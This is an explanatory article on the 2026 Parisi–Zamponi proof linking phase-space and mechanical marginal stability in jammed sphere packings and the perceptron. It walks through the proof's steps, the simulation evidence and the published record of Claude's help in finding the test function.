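The intermediate steps also give little reason to expect that the calculation will work. It gets longer at every step up to the substitution for f″, and the useful result appears only after four of the seven terms have dropped out. Parisi and Zamponi call the idea of integrating against a test function trivial to derive, and the choice of function the crucial part. Claude suggested the function in the conversation they published with the paper.

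Nobody could have found this test function by first trying candidates on the simpler toy model of 2014, as one normally would. In that model J is zero everywhere, so f is the step function s, and s(1 − s) is zero at every t except the jump.

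## The harder step: showing that an integral is not zero

The calculation with the test function ends with (1 − a − b)K = 0. If K were zero, this equation would hold for any value of a + b. Parisi and Zamponi say the only tricky point of the proof is showing that K isn't zero.

K is the integral of p₁f(1 − f) over all t. The factor f(1 − f) is positive when f is between 0 and 1 and negative when f is outside that range. Even a small excursion outside the range matters, because the factor is already −0.24 at f = −0.2, while its maximum is only 0.25, at f = 1/2. If f stayed below zero over a long enough stretch, the negative and positive parts of the integral could cancel.

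It is enough to show that p₁ > 0 and 0 ≤ f ≤ 1. The integrand p₁f(1 − f) is then never negative, so parts of the integral can't cancel. Since f is continuous and goes from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right, it equals 1/2 somewhere, and the integrand is positive around that point. The integral K is therefore positive, and a + b = 1.

The computed f lies between 0 and 1, and Parisi and Zamponi say this is enough to conclude that K > 0. I think that's fair. Unlike checking an exact identity, checking the sign of an integral takes only a few digits, as long as the numerical error is smaller than the integral. A physicist could reasonably stop there, but the proof would then depend on a numerical solution for f, and Parisi and Zamponi wanted a proof that didn't.

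### p₁ has no zeros

Since p₁ comes from a probability, it can't be negative, but one still has to show that it is never zero.

At such a point the slope p₁′ would be zero too, because a curve that reaches zero with any other slope goes on to negative values. Now look at the equation:

(c/2) p₁″ = (a − cs) p₁ + (b − cs) t p₁′ − (c²/2)(p₁′J′ + p₁J″)

Every term on the right contains p₁ or p₁′. If both are zero at one point, p₁″ is zero there too, so neither the height nor the slope ever starts to change, and p₁ would be zero for all t. A pendulum that hangs straight down with no speed stays still for the same reason. The general result is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, by which the value and slope at one point determine the whole solution. But p₁ follows power laws with positive coefficients at both ends, so it can't be zero for all t. Therefore p₁ is positive everywhere.

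### The upper bound on f

The equation for f was

(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cs) t f′

Suppose that f rises above 1 somewhere. Since it tends to 1 on the far left and to 0 on the far right, it must have a highest point at some finite t. The curve is flat there, so f′ = 0, and the last two terms vanish. This leaves

f″ = −2f(1 − f)

If the highest value were 1.2, f″ would be +0.48 there. But a positive f″ means the curve bends upwards, as at the bottom of a valley, which is impossible at a peak. The same contradiction arises for any highest value above 1, so f never exceeds 1.

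### The same argument below zero

The same argument does not work for the lower bound. Suppose that f has a lowest point at which it equals −0.2. The formula gives f″ = −2 × (−0.2) × 1.2, which is +0.48 again. A positive f″ is consistent with a lowest point, so there is no contradiction.

The formula allows only one kind of flat point in each range of f:

| Value of f at a flat point | Sign of f″ | Kind of flat point |
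| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | Positive | Minimum |
| Between 0 and 1 | Negative | Maximum |
| Below 0 | Positive | Minimum |

If f rose above 1 and came back, it would have a maximum above 1, which the first row excludes. The last row allows a minimum below 0, so this argument doesn't rule out f dropping below 0 and coming back.

Closely related equations do have solutions that dip. *Sharp interface limit of the Fisher-KPP equation* (2009) recalls the standard facts about one of them,

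U″ + vU′ + U(1 − U) = 0

with U equal to 1 on the far left and 0 on the far right. It describes a wave that travels at speed v without changing shape. If v is at least 2, U is positive and falls steadily. For any positive v below 2 there is still a solution, but it changes sign. When U is small, the equation is nearly that of a spring with friction v, and a spring with too little friction overshoots its resting position.

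The "friction" in the equation for f depends on t. At the actual values of b and c, it is below the corresponding threshold near t = 0 and above it for t greater than about 0.8, so comparing it with the threshold doesn't determine whether f overshoots.

### Is there more than one J?

Parisi and Zamponi write that the equation for J has a discrete family of solutions, J₀, J₁, J₂ and so on, numbered by how many times the corresponding f crosses zero. In every one except J₀, f is negative somewhere. If so, something other than the limiting equation (the one that holds in the strip at large y) must determine which solution is right.

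This contradicts Charbonneau and colleagues, who reported a unique solution for each c. A short argument shows that they were right. Suppose that J₁ and J₂ are any two solutions with the required values at the ends, and let w be their difference. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(c/2) w″ = [(−b + cs) t + (c²/4)(J₁′ + J₂′)] w′ + w

The lone s has dropped out, and w is zero at both ends. If w were positive anywhere, it would have a highest point, with w′ = 0 and (c/2)w″ = w > 0. A peak can't bend upwards, so w is never positive. Exchanging J₁ and J₂ shows that it is never negative either. The two solutions are therefore the same, and there are no others for the proof to exclude. (The linear equation for p₁, by contrast, does have such a family.)

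However, uniqueness doesn't determine the sign of f. The slow travelling waves are also unique, up to a shift along the line, but they change sign. So the lower bound still needs an argument.

### Back to the fuller equations

Parisi and Zamponi get the lower bound from the equations that hold before one zooms in on the strip, in which everything depends on both the level y and the gap h. In these equations, ĵ(y, h) is the correction to the hard spheres' sharp edge, and J is its shape inside the strip. The function γ(y) encodes the distances between replicas and falls as y^(−c) at large y. They define

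F(y, h) = s(h) − γ(y) ĵ″(y, h)

where the primes now mean derivatives with respect to h. Inside the strip, F becomes f.

The equation for ĵ contains the step function in several places. They disappear if one combines the edge and its correction into a single function, u = ĵ − h²s/(2γ). The equation then becomes

∂u/∂y = (γ̇/2y) [u″ + y(u′)²]

where γ̇ is the derivative of γ with respect to y. Parisi's theory of spin glasses leads to an equation of the same form. In these terms F is simply −γu″. Differentiating twice with respect to h and multiplying by −γ gives

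∂F/∂y = (γ̇/2y) F″ + γ̇ u′F′ + (γ̇/γ) F(1 − F)

The product F(1 − F) has two origins. F comes from the change of γ with y, and −F² comes from differentiating (u′)² twice.

Since γ shrinks as y grows, γ̇ is negative and so is the coefficient of F″. Followed towards larger y, this is diffusion in reverse, with smooth shapes sharpening instead of spreading out. So one has to start at the innermost level of the hierarchy, where y is largest, and work down to y = 1. If τ measures how far y has come down, then

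∂F/∂τ = (|γ̇|/2y) F″ + |γ̇| u′F′ + (|γ̇|/γ) F(1 − F)

This is an equation of Fisher–KPP type. Ronald Fisher published the original in 1937 to describe how an advantageous gene spreads through a population, and Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov studied a more general version in the same year. In Fisher's setting, F is the fraction of the population at each place that carries the gene. The first term describes carriers moving at random. The second shifts the whole pattern sideways. The last describes the gene's growth, which needs both carriers and non-carriers, so it stops when F is 0 or 1.

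At the starting level ĵ is zero, so F is the step function, which is 0 or 1 everywhere. In the gene picture, everyone to the left of h = 0 carries the gene and nobody to the right does.

### Why F stays between 0 and 1

In the analogy, F is a fraction of a population, so it can't be negative or exceed 1. In the jamming theory, F isn't a fraction, so the bounds have to be derived from its equation, using the maximum principle. The simplest example of this principle is heat in a metal bar. If every part of the bar starts between 0 and 100 degrees, and its ends stay in that range, then no part ever gets colder than 0 or hotter than 100. Heat flows from hot to cold, so the coldest point can only warm up.

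When F first reaches 0 at some point, the values around that point are all 0 or higher. Diffusion moves F towards the average of its surroundings, so if the neighbouring values are 0.3 and 0.1, it pushes F up. The wind term can move values around, but it can't create a value lower than any already there. The growth term is zero because F is zero. So nothing pushes F below 0. Likewise, F can't rise above 1, because at F = 1 diffusion can only lower it and the growth term is again zero.

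This argument works because F starts as a step function, which is never negative, and the equation can't make it negative later. The starting point matters because if F were already −0.2 somewhere, the growth term would be negative there and push F further down. The argument about the lowest point of f failed because the equation for f has only conditions at its two ends and no earlier state to rely on.

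Mathematicians treat the result as standard for ordinary Fisher–KPP equations. For instance, *Traveling-wave behavior for Fisher-KPP equations in the hyperbolic space* (2026) simply states that a bounded solution that starts between 0 and 1 stays there.

### What the paper only sketches

Parisi and Zamponi call this part of the proof a sketch. At the moment when F first touches 0, the argument shows only that F isn't decreasing at a definite rate. Every term could be exactly zero, so the argument doesn't settle what happens next. The usual remedy is to add or subtract a tiny multiple of τ to make the inequalities strict, then let that multiple shrink to zero. One also has to check that F stays at 1 far to the left and 0 far to the right. Parisi and Zamponi mention both tasks and refer to textbooks. I don't see any reason to worry about either.

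The last step is less routine because the maximum principle applies to F, but K contains f. If F approaches f inside the strip as y grows, then f must also lie between 0 and 1, since a limit of numbers in that range is in it too. Parisi and Zamponi note that a complete existence proof would require showing that F approaches f, and that they have not attempted it. The 2014 numerical solution supports this convergence, so the self-contained proof still relies on the computer, though less directly than by looking at a plot of f.

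### A lower bound from J alone

The detour through F is unnecessary. The attempt to bound f from below failed because it used only the equation for f at a flat point, where J drops out, and not the equation for J, which contains more information.

First, J never rises. At a flat point of J, its equation reduces to

(c/2) J″ = J − s

J can't have a highest point above 1, because J″ would have to be zero or negative there, but J − s is positive. For the same reason, it can't have a lowest point below 0, so J stays between 0 and 1. On the left, where s = 1, any flat point with J below 1 is a maximum. If J came down from 1 and rose again on that side, it would have to pass through a minimum, so it can't rise there. On the right, where s = 0, any flat point with J above 0 is a minimum. If J rose on that side, it would have to pass through a maximum before returning to 0, so it can't rise there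 either. Therefore J′ is zero or negative everywhere.

Next, recall that the equation for J can be written as a formula for f:

f = (−b + cs) t J′ + J + (c²/4)(J′)²

For t ≥ 0 the first term is −btJ′, which is zero or positive because J′ is zero or negative. The third term is a square, so it can't be negative either. J is positive because it can't reach zero at a finite t, for much the same reason as p₁. So f is positive for all t ≥ 0.

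On the left the first term has the opposite sign, and f could in principle be negative. Suppose that f = 0 at some negative t. Since f = 1 + (c/2)J″ there, J″ must equal −2/c. Putting this into the formula for f′ from the previous calculation gives

f′ = (1 − b) J′ + (2/c)(b − c) t

With the actual exponents, this is about 0.29J′ + 1.41t. The first term is zero or negative and the second is negative, so f can only cross zero while decreasing. If f were negative somewhere to the left of t = 0, it would have to cross zero while increasing to reach its positive value at t = 0. That is impossible, so f is positive everywhere.

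Together with the upper bound, this shows that K > 0 without using a second variable, a Fisher–KPP equation or the unproved limit. The argument still depends on the assumption that J exists, as does the rest of the calculation. It also holds for every c between 0 and 1, with the corresponding positive p₁. So K is never zero in that range, and a + b = 1 exactly when D = 2N.

### How far this step is simple

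The published version of this step is clearly less simple than the calculation with the test function. It is longer, uses an equation with two variables, and depends on a limit that nobody has proved. It also contains a false statement about the solutions for J, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

The methods were not new, though. *A Dynamic Programming Approach to the Parisi Functional*, a 2015 paper on the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model (the spin-glass model for which Parisi found replica symmetry breaking), proved that the second derivative of the solution to the spin-glass equation lies between 0 and 1. The bound on F is the same kind of statement about hard spheres. In October 2026, *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* derived such bounds again, as preliminary estimates, using the maximum principle and inequalities that the equation preserves.

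Zamponi told Live Science that a pure mathematician who works full time on equations like these might have spotted the solution. That seems especially plausible for the positivity of K, because the argument through J needs only the signs of a few terms at well-chosen points and is about as elementary as the two cancellations. This step was hard mostly because of the route the paper took.

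## The mechanical argument, simulated packings, and what the proof establishes

Matthieu Wyart and collaborators derived two relations between the physical exponents of jamming, α = 1/(2 + θ) and κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ), without using replicas or assuming infinitely many dimensions. They started from what happens when someone pulls apart two touching spheres in a jammed packing. The 2014 theory gives the same two relations only if a + b = 1.

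### Opening one contact

Wyart (2012), in *Stability at Random Close Packing*, considered n frictionless hard spheres in a box whose walls press inwards. Such a packing is isostatic, meaning it has just enough contacts to be rigid. If one contact opens, the spheres can move in exactly one way that keeps all the other contacts closed. Physicists call this motion a floppy mode.

Now push the two spheres of one contact apart by a small distance s, measured in sphere diameters, and let the rest of the packing follow along the floppy mode. Two effects change the volume V of the box. The contact force f already pushes the two spheres apart, so opening the contact releases an amount of work sf, which moves the walls outwards. But the other touching pairs also slide sideways past each other. When two spheres slide sideways by x, the distance between their centres would grow by about x²/2, so they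 have to move closer by that amount to stay in contact. This happens at nearly every contact, and it shrinks the packing. If p is the pressure and f̄ the mean force, the two effects add up to

p δV = s f − A n f̄ s²

where A is a number of order one.

For small s the first term is larger and the box expands. Once s exceeds s* = f/(A n f̄), the box is smaller than it was at the start. If the spheres can move that far, the packing isn't stable, because there is a denser arrangement within reach. (The volume has to rise a little first, but for a weak contact the rise is tiny.)

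The motion can stop before that if two spheres that nearly touched come into contact and block the floppy mode. Neighbours move relative to each other by about s, so the smallest gap, h_min, closes when s is about h_min. The packing is stable if h_min is smaller than s* even for the weakest contact.

Both lengths shrink as the packing gets larger. The chance that a contact has a force below f grows as f^(1+θ), so the weakest of roughly n forces is about n^(−1/(1+θ)) times the mean. Dividing by n gives s* ~ n^(−(2+θ)/(1+θ)). The same reasoning for gaps gives h_min ~ n^(−1/(1−α)). For h_min to stay below s* in large packings, the exponents must satisfy

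1/(1 − α) ≥ (2 + θ)/(1 + θ)

which rearranges to α ≥ 1/(2 + θ).

For example, with 1,000 spheres, θ = 0.42311 and every unknown constant set to 1, the weakest force is about 0.8% of the mean and s* is about 8 millionths of a diameter. The smallest gap is also about 8 millionths if α = 0.41269, but it would be about 52 millionths if α = 0.3. The weakest contact could then open far enough to make the packing denser before any gap closed. With a million spheres, the smallest gap at α = 0.3 would be about 44 times s*, compared with about 7 times for 1,000 spheres.

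### Assumptions, and the step from a bound to an equality

The particles have to be frictionless spheres, because friction or an elongated shape changes the balance between contacts and possible motions. Wyart also treated the forces as independent draws from a power law that holds down to the weakest force.

The floppy mode has to extend through the whole packing, and neighbouring spheres have to move relative to each other by about as much as each sphere moves. In an ordinary elastic solid, the second condition fails far from the disturbance, because neighbours there move almost together. Wyart argued from the elastic energy of an isostatic network that in such a network the condition holds at any distance, and earlier simulations of the softest modes gave the same result.

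The riskiest assumption was that opening one of the weakest contacts creates a mode as widespread as the mode created by opening a typical contact. Wyart called this a hypothesis and worked out how the bound would change if it were false.

Even if all of this holds, it gives only an inequality, and the case for equality depends on how packings form. Suppose α is below the bound. Opening the weakest contact then leads to a new contact elsewhere, with a force much larger than the weakest forces in the packing. That new force changes the other contact forces by a similar amount, in random directions. Many weak contacts would need a negative force to hold, which hard spheres can't provide, so they open too and set off further openings. This avalanche continues until the packing satisfies the bound. Nothing then drives the packing much further, so it should stop close to the bound.

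This argument is plausible, but it isn't a derivation, because it assumes that the rearrangements stop soon after they can. Another way of preparing a packing could in principle leave it well inside the stable region. Wyart pointed to simulations in which sheared packings yield in avalanches of all sizes, as expected at the edge of stability. The measurements available in 2012 were consistent with equality but too imprecise to establish it.

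### Two kinds of weak contact

The assumption about the weakest contacts was wrong for many of them. *Low-energy non-linear excitations in sphere packings* (Lerner, Düring and Wyart, 2013) showed that a contact can be weak for two reasons. Opening some weak contacts moves the whole packing, as Wyart had assumed, but hardly compresses or expands it. Opening others moves only a few spheres by much and leaves the rest nearly still. A typical example is a sphere squeezed between neighbours that lie almost in one plane with its centre, where a single weak contact keeps it from popping out of that plane.

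θ still denotes the force exponent of the first, extended kind, which obeys the bound above. The second, localised kind has its own exponent, θ_loc. For this kind, only a few spheres near the contact contribute to the shrinking, so s* no longer contains the factor 1/n. The gap that stops the motion is also far away, where the spheres barely move, so the contact opens much further before that gap closes. These two changes give the bound α ≥ (1 − θ_loc)/2.

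In simulated packings, Lerner and colleagues measured α ≈ 0.38, θ ≈ 0.44 and θ_loc ≈ 0.17. Both bounds require α to be at least about 0.41, and they attributed the small shortfall to numerical error. They also tested stability more directly by calculating, for each contact, whether opening it would lead to a denser packing. This was true of about two contacts per packing, regardless of its size. If packings were stable by a wide margin, large ones should have no such contacts, and if they were far from stable, the number should grow with n. This count is better evidence for marginal stability than the fitted exponents because it doesn't depend on fitting a power law.

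### The relation for κ

The remaining exponent, κ, describes the spheres' residual motion just short of jamming, when they collide instead of resting against each other. In *The force distribution affects vibrational properties in hard sphere glasses*, DeGiuli, Lerner and colleagues (2014) treated the colliding pairs as springs. A pair with an average gap h exerts an average force proportional to 1/h and has a stiffness proportional to 1/h². Stiffness is therefore proportional to the square of the force, so weak contacts act as very soft springs.

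To estimate how soft the packing is, cut the weakest fraction q of the extended contacts. This creates a fraction of about q of floppy modes. In the uncut packing, these springs resist the same motions a little. Their forces reach up to about q^(1/(1+θ)) and their stiffnesses up to about q^(2/(1+θ)), both relative to typical values. Only the fraction q of the springs resists, so the frequency ω of these modes follows

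ω² ~ q^(1 + 2/(1+θ)) = q^((3+θ)/(1+θ))

A mode of frequency ω contributes 1/ω² to the mean square displacement, so the whole group contributes q/ω², which works out to ω^(−4/(3+θ)) and is largest for the slowest modes. The compressive forces in the contacts reduce ω² by an amount proportional to the typical gap h, so a stable packing can't have modes much below ω² ~ h, and a marginally stable one has modes right down to that limit.

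At the limit, the contribution becomes h^(−2/(3+θ)). This multiplies h², the mean square displacement of a sphere that rattles independently in its cage. Since h shrinks as 1/p, the result is Δ ~ p^(−κ) with

κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ)

An earlier version of the mechanical theory assumed that all the springs had similar stiffness and obtained κ = 1.5. DeGiuli and colleagues found the correction after seeing 1.41574 in a preprint of the 2014 theory. The agreement on κ is therefore closer to an explanation after the fact than to a prediction, which the relation for α was. Even so, the derivation of κ uses nothing from the replica calculation and has no adjustable constant in the exponent.

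### From the identity to the mechanical relations

The 2014 theory has α = a/b, θ = (c − a)/(b − c) and κ = 1 + c, with b = (1 + c)/2. If a + b = 1, one can write everything in terms of b, since a = 1 − b and c = 2b − 1. Then

θ = (3b − 2)/(1 − b)

so 2 + θ = b/(1 − b), and its inverse is (1 − b)/b = a/b = α. Adding one more gives 3 + θ = 1/(1 − b), so 2 − 2/(3 + θ) = 2 − 2(1 − b) = 2b, which is 1 + c = κ. These are the two mechanical relations.

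Within the 2014 theory, each of the two mechanical relations holds exactly when a + b = 1, so they count as one success for the mechanical theory. Without assuming a + b = 1, the relation b = (1 + c)/2 gives 2 + θ = (1 − a)/(1 − b) and 3 + θ = (2 − a − b)/(1 − b). The relation for κ then reduces to 2 − a − b = 1, which is equivalent to a + b = 1. The relation for α reduces to (b − a)(a + b − 1) = 0. If b equalled a, α would be 1 and a sphere would have infinitely many neighbours just beyond contact, so this relation also requires a + b = 1.

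In these variables, Wyart's inequality α ≥ 1/(2 + θ) becomes (b − a)(a + b − 1) ≥ 0. Since b is larger than a, this means a + b ≥ 1. The calculation with the test function gave c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K with K positive, so the mechanical bound is equivalent to D ≤ 2N. Phase-space marginal stability means that D = 2N. In the scaling equations, a packing that just meets the mechanical bound therefore satisfies the same condition as a solution at the edge of instability, although the two conditions come from quite different pictures.

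The 2014 toy model illustrates the inequality. With c = 0.4, a + b is 0.991, α is 0.416, and 1/(2 + θ) is 0.423, so the bound fails. With c = 0.5, a + b is 1.139 and α is 0.519, well above the required 0.409. Candidates on one side of the correct c would be mechanically unstable, and those on the other side more stable than necessary.

### Tests in simulated packings

When the infinite-dimensional values appeared, measurements of the force exponent seemed to contradict them. The theory gives θ = 0.42311, while published values in low dimensions ranged from 0 to 0.42 and depended on how the packing was made. Measurements of the gap exponent were much more consistent, at about 0.40 in every dimension from two upwards.

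Localised contacts explain the difference. In a mixture of two power laws, the one with the smaller exponent dominates at the weakest forces, so measuring all the contacts together in two or three dimensions gives an exponent close to θ_loc. In *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations*, Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2014) found a simple way to separate the two kinds of contact. A sphere in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 contacts to stay in place. If it has exactly that many and one of them is weak, the other d almost certainly lie nearly in one plane with its centre, and the sphere can buckle. They called spheres with exactly d + 1 contacts bucklers, and put the forces on them in one group and all other forces in another.

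The team made about 100 packings of 16,384 equal spheres in three dimensions and about 100 in four, and 100 packings of 4,096 disks of two sizes in two dimensions. Each packing started as overlapping soft spheres. The program repeatedly minimised their energy and shrank their radii until they only just touched. It then removed the rattlers, which are loose spheres that carry no force. The team kept only packings with exactly the isostatic number of contacts and calculated the forces from the contact geometry.

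When all the forces were analyzed together, the exponent rose with dimension. When they were split into two groups, each group followed a power law that didn't change between two, three and four dimensions. One exponent was consistent with 0.42311, and the other with 0.17462, the value of θ_loc that follows from α = 0.41269 if the second bound is an equality. In three dimensions, packings of 1,024 spheres gave the same curves as packings of 16,384. The measured curves run parallel to lines of the predicted slope, which is convincing evidence but can't distinguish 0.423 from, say, 0.43.

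A smaller set of packings in five to eight dimensions showed why the infinite-dimensional theory has only one force exponent. The number of contacts per sphere clusters around 2d, and the share of bucklers, the spheres with only d + 1 contacts, falls exponentially as d grows and vanishes in the limit.

Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-size effects in the microscopic critical properties of jammed configurations*, tested the exponents more strictly. In a packing of n spheres the smallest gaps are about n^(−1/(1−α)), so a power law can't continue below that. If one rescales the gaps by this factor, the curves for packings of different sizes should coincide only if α is right. This is a better test than fitting a slope, because a fitted slope depends on where one takes the power law to begin and end.

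They compared four kinds of packing, with between one and five and a half million particles for each size of packing.

| Packing | Gaps, predicted α = 0.413 | Extended forces, predicted θ = 0.423 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal spheres in 3 dimensions | Agree | Agree |
| Disks of varied size in 2 dimensions | Agree after a logarithmic correction | Agree |
| Nearly crystalline spheres in 3 dimensions | Disagree, α ≈ 0.33 | Agree over a smaller range |
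| Mari–Kurchan model | Curves coincide, but the slope is still off | Agree |

For equal spheres, the rescaled gap curves coincided over almost seven powers of ten, and the forces followed the predicted law over at least three. Both results held whether the packing reached jamming by compressing hard spheres or by decompressing soft ones. The correction in two dimensions contains a fitted number, so the agreement there is somewhat weaker evidence.

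The Mari–Kurchan model adds a random shift to the distance between each pair of spheres, so a sphere's neighbours are hardly ever neighbours of each other, as in infinitely many dimensions. Its cumulative gap curves were still steeper than predicted, as if α were smaller, even though one would expect this model to match the theory best. The team attributed this to the very dense packings that the random shifts allow, which make a given number of spheres behave like a much smaller system. The slope moved slowly towards the predicted value in larger packings, but a clean test would need packings orders of magnitude larger.

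The nearly crystalline packings are a real exception to Wyart's bound. Their spheres sat on a cubic lattice and differed in size by only 3%. Their α of 0.33 is well below the 0.41 that the bound requires, even though the packings are stable and isostatic. The derivation of the bound implicitly assumes that the spheres' positions are uncorrelated, which isn't true on a lattice. So the mechanical relations hold for disordered packings but not for every jammed state. *Universal Jamming Criticality and Self-Organizing Principles* (Zhang, Si and colleagues, July 2026) examines jammed elastic packings from disorder to the limit of a perfect crystal.

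Experiments give less precise values than the simulations, but one has tested whether the mechanical relation still holds when the exponents change, which the simulations don't do. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental observations of marginal criticality in granular materials*, measured the forces between photoelastic disks, which transmit polarised light differently when squeezed. They found θ = 0.44 ± 0.02 and α = 0.43 ± 0.03. Then they sheared the packing back and forth at constant area. As it approached yielding, both exponents changed substantially but still satisfied the mechanical relation.

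The relation between the exponents therefore seems to hold in more cases than their specific values do, as expected if the relation comes from marginal stability alone and the values also depend on other conditions, such as the packing being the same in all directions.

### What the proof establishes

Within the infinite-dimensional theory, phase-space marginal stability implies both mechanical relations exactly. Before 2026, physicists knew this only from numerical solutions, which they could make as precise as they liked. Wyart had derived a bound and given a plausible reason why packings should satisfy it as an equality. The proof shows that in the infinite-dimensional setting, this equality follows from the equations of the 2014 theory.

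Parisi and Zamponi describe this as an equivalence between the two kinds of marginal stability, which is a little stronger than what they prove. Their open problems include the converse, deriving the structure of clusters within clusters from a packing at the edge of mechanical stability. A limited converse does hold if one assumes the scaling equations. Since K is positive for every c between 0 and 1, the mechanical relation a + b = 1 then implies D = 2N, the integral condition for phase-space marginal stability. But the scaling equations already contain the nested clusters that a full converse would have to derive.

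The paper also assumes several results from 2014. One is that the full solution exists. Michel Talagrand and Dmitry Panchenko made the corresponding theory rigorous for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of spin glasses, but nobody has extended their work to hard spheres. Another is that the solution takes the scaling form at large y. The 2014 numerical check would probably satisfy most physicists on this point, but a mathematician would say that the theorem is about the scaling equations, and that their link to hard spheres is still unproved.

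The proof also doesn't give a formula for c. The mechanical theory doesn't give one either, because in infinitely many dimensions it has only two relations among three exponents, which leaves one exponent free. The proof confirms those two relations but doesn't add a third.

This also limits what the proof can explain about real packings. Wyart's argument works in any dimension, so it gives a reason for the relation α = 1/(2 + θ) to hold in three dimensions, but not for α to be about 0.41 in both three and infinitely many dimensions. At most phase transitions, fluctuations over long distances change the exponents in low dimensions. Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues suggested in 2014 that jamming might be an exception because it has no thermal fluctuations, or because elastic forces reach across the whole packing, but left the question unanswered. The 2026 proof doesn't help answer it, because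 dimension doesn't appear in the scaling equations.

### The same equations in a perceptron

The exponents of jamming also appear in a problem with no packed spheres, the perceptron, which is a neural network with a single neuron. It multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and responds according to whether this score is high enough. In the spherical version, the list of weights has a fixed length, so it corresponds to a point on a sphere in n dimensions. Each of m random input patterns must score above a chosen margin. When m is small, many points on the sphere satisfy all m constraints. As m grows, the allowed region shrinks until nothing is left.

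In the perceptron, the amount by which a score exceeds the margin is like the gap between two spheres, and a constraint that is only just satisfied is like a contact. If the margin is negative, the allowed region can break up into separate pieces, as the possible arrangements of a glass do. Franz and Parisi (2015) found in *The simplest model of jamming* that in this case the perceptron becomes isostatic at the threshold and has the same exponents as hard spheres. With a positive margin, it has too few contacts to be isostatic, and the exponents don't appear.

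They also modified the perceptron into a random linear programming problem, which is isostatic at its threshold but has no power laws for small gaps and weak forces. Having exactly enough contacts is therefore not sufficient to produce the power laws. This fits the proof, which relies on marginal stability and doesn't use the number of contacts.

The proof depends on the exact form of the equations, so to see whether it applies to the perceptron, one has to compare the equations as well as the exponents. In the replica theory of the spherical perceptron, the function that corresponds to u (the sharp edge and its correction combined) obeys the same equation as for hard spheres, and near the threshold it starts from the same edge. The equations for the probability P differ by a factor e^h, which appears for hard spheres because the available volume grows steeply with distance in many dimensions.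 Inside the strip, h goes to zero, so this factor becomes 1. Marginal stability again requires an integral of P(γu″)² to have the same value for every y. The integral's prefactor contains m/n instead of the density, but this prefactor drops out when one differentiates the condition to get N/D = 1/2.

J, p₁ and the integral condition satisfy the same equations in both problems, so the proof with the test function f(1 − f) also gives a + b = 1 for the perceptron. In both cases, the proof assumes that the full solution exists and takes the scaling form.

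The result may extend to other models in the same way. In *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017), Franz, Parisi and colleagues conjectured that a large class of problems with continuous variables and many constraints has "the same scaling solution" at the point where the constraints become impossible to satisfy. Wherever that is true, the identity follows without a new calculation. It may also apply to the perceptron in *Critical jammed phase of the linear perceptron* (2019), where the penalty is proportional to each violation. There the jamming exponents hold throughout a phase in which the constraints cannot all be satisfied. Violated constraints have no counterpart in a packing of hard spheres, so one would have to compare the equations again.

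No paper extending or shortening the proof seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but mathematicians have made progress on the foundations of the perceptron. In *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, Chen and Mourrat (2026) report that OpenAI and, separately, P. M. Aronow and Patrick Lopatto obtained exact formulas in 2026 for the free energy of the spherical perceptron, at every temperature and for every ratio of patterns to weights. The replica theory starts from this free energy. Chen and Mourrat also proved a formula for a narrower class of perceptrons and explained which structure the general case should share.

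No comparable result exists for hard spheres, so a fully rigorous proof of a + b = 1 may well come first for the perceptron. That proof would also have to establish the scaling form near the threshold, which a formula for the free energy doesn't provide by itself.

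## The record of the conversation with Claude

Parisi and Zamponi deposited the full text of their conversations with Claude in Zenodo, an open archive for research material. Readers can use it to assess how much of the proof came from Claude and how much from the two physicists, though they can check the proof itself from the equations alone. Zamponi told Physics World that when an AI sparks a new idea, its "thought processes" should be public.

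The record is a bit like a case report in medicine, where a doctor describes one patient in detail and has no comparison group.

### From a C++ program to a proof

Parisi had the idea of asking an AI. He and Zamponi chose Claude for its coding and mathematical reasoning, and saw the old problem as an ideal test for the new models, according to Avico (2026), in *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale*.

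Before working on the proof, Claude had to study the differential equations numerically and write a C++ program that solves them to high precision. This was a sensible place to start because the physicists already knew that a is 0.29213. If Claude had misread the equations, its program would almost certainly have given a different value, and they would have noticed.

Because of the numerical work, the conversation also contained the equations and a program for solving them by the time Claude was asked for a proof. Such a program can test a proposed identity between integrals by evaluating both sides, which usually differ in the first few digits if the identity is wrong. It's hard to say whether any of this helped Claude find the proof, since Parisi and Zamponi don't report a run without the numerical work.

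Parisi and Zamponi asked for an analytic proof only at the end. Zamponi paraphrased the request as "If a + b = 1, can you prove why?" Claude therefore started with the exact relation to prove and strong numerical evidence that it was true. This was much easier than starting with six exponents and no known connection between them.

The conversation contains 40 prompts. Live Science presents this as the number needed to get a publishable solution, but some of the 40 were about the C++ program, so fewer were about the proof. Parisi and Zamponi mention one conversation with 40 prompts but also several conversations in the archive, so there may be more prompts. The number is also a poor measure of human help, because one prompt might just tell the model to continue while another might contain the idea needed for the next step.

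Claude Opus 4.7 produced the main derivation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic sells as a cheaper and less capable model, refined some minor steps.

Parisi sent the output, a file in the LaTeX format that physicists and mathematicians use for papers, to Zamponi, who read it on a plane. Zamponi recalls seeing immediately that the core idea was correct, although the file contained errors. The physicists pointed out inconsistencies in an early version, and Claude corrected them. They then had Claude write up the proof in mathematical language, checked the draft, and edited it for accuracy and readability. They also cut some passages they found obscure and unnecessary for the proof.

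### How a model could find the test function

The paper doesn't explain how Claude arrived at the test function f(1 − f). Claude could have worked backwards from the stability condition, since f(1 − f) is the only suitable function of f that leads to that condition's two integrals.

That would explain the choice of function better than the decision to use a test function at all. It would also depend on knowing the target, which the physicists had supplied.

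Asking Claude wouldn't settle whether it reached the proof this way. A language model's explanation of how it got a result is more text from the same model, and it can be a good reconstruction without being an accurate history. People's accounts of their own reasoning have the same problem, but a mathematician may have kept rough work to check the account against.

A published conversation may not fill this gap. Anthropic has released a record of another proof by Claude, with notes that Claude wrote afterwards. In one note, Claude warns that the export lacks its private reasoning, the text that a model generates for itself before it answers. Readers can see only how long each silent interval lasted. If the jamming conversation also lacks this reasoning, it shows what Claude told the physicists and when, but not which test functions Claude tried and dropped.

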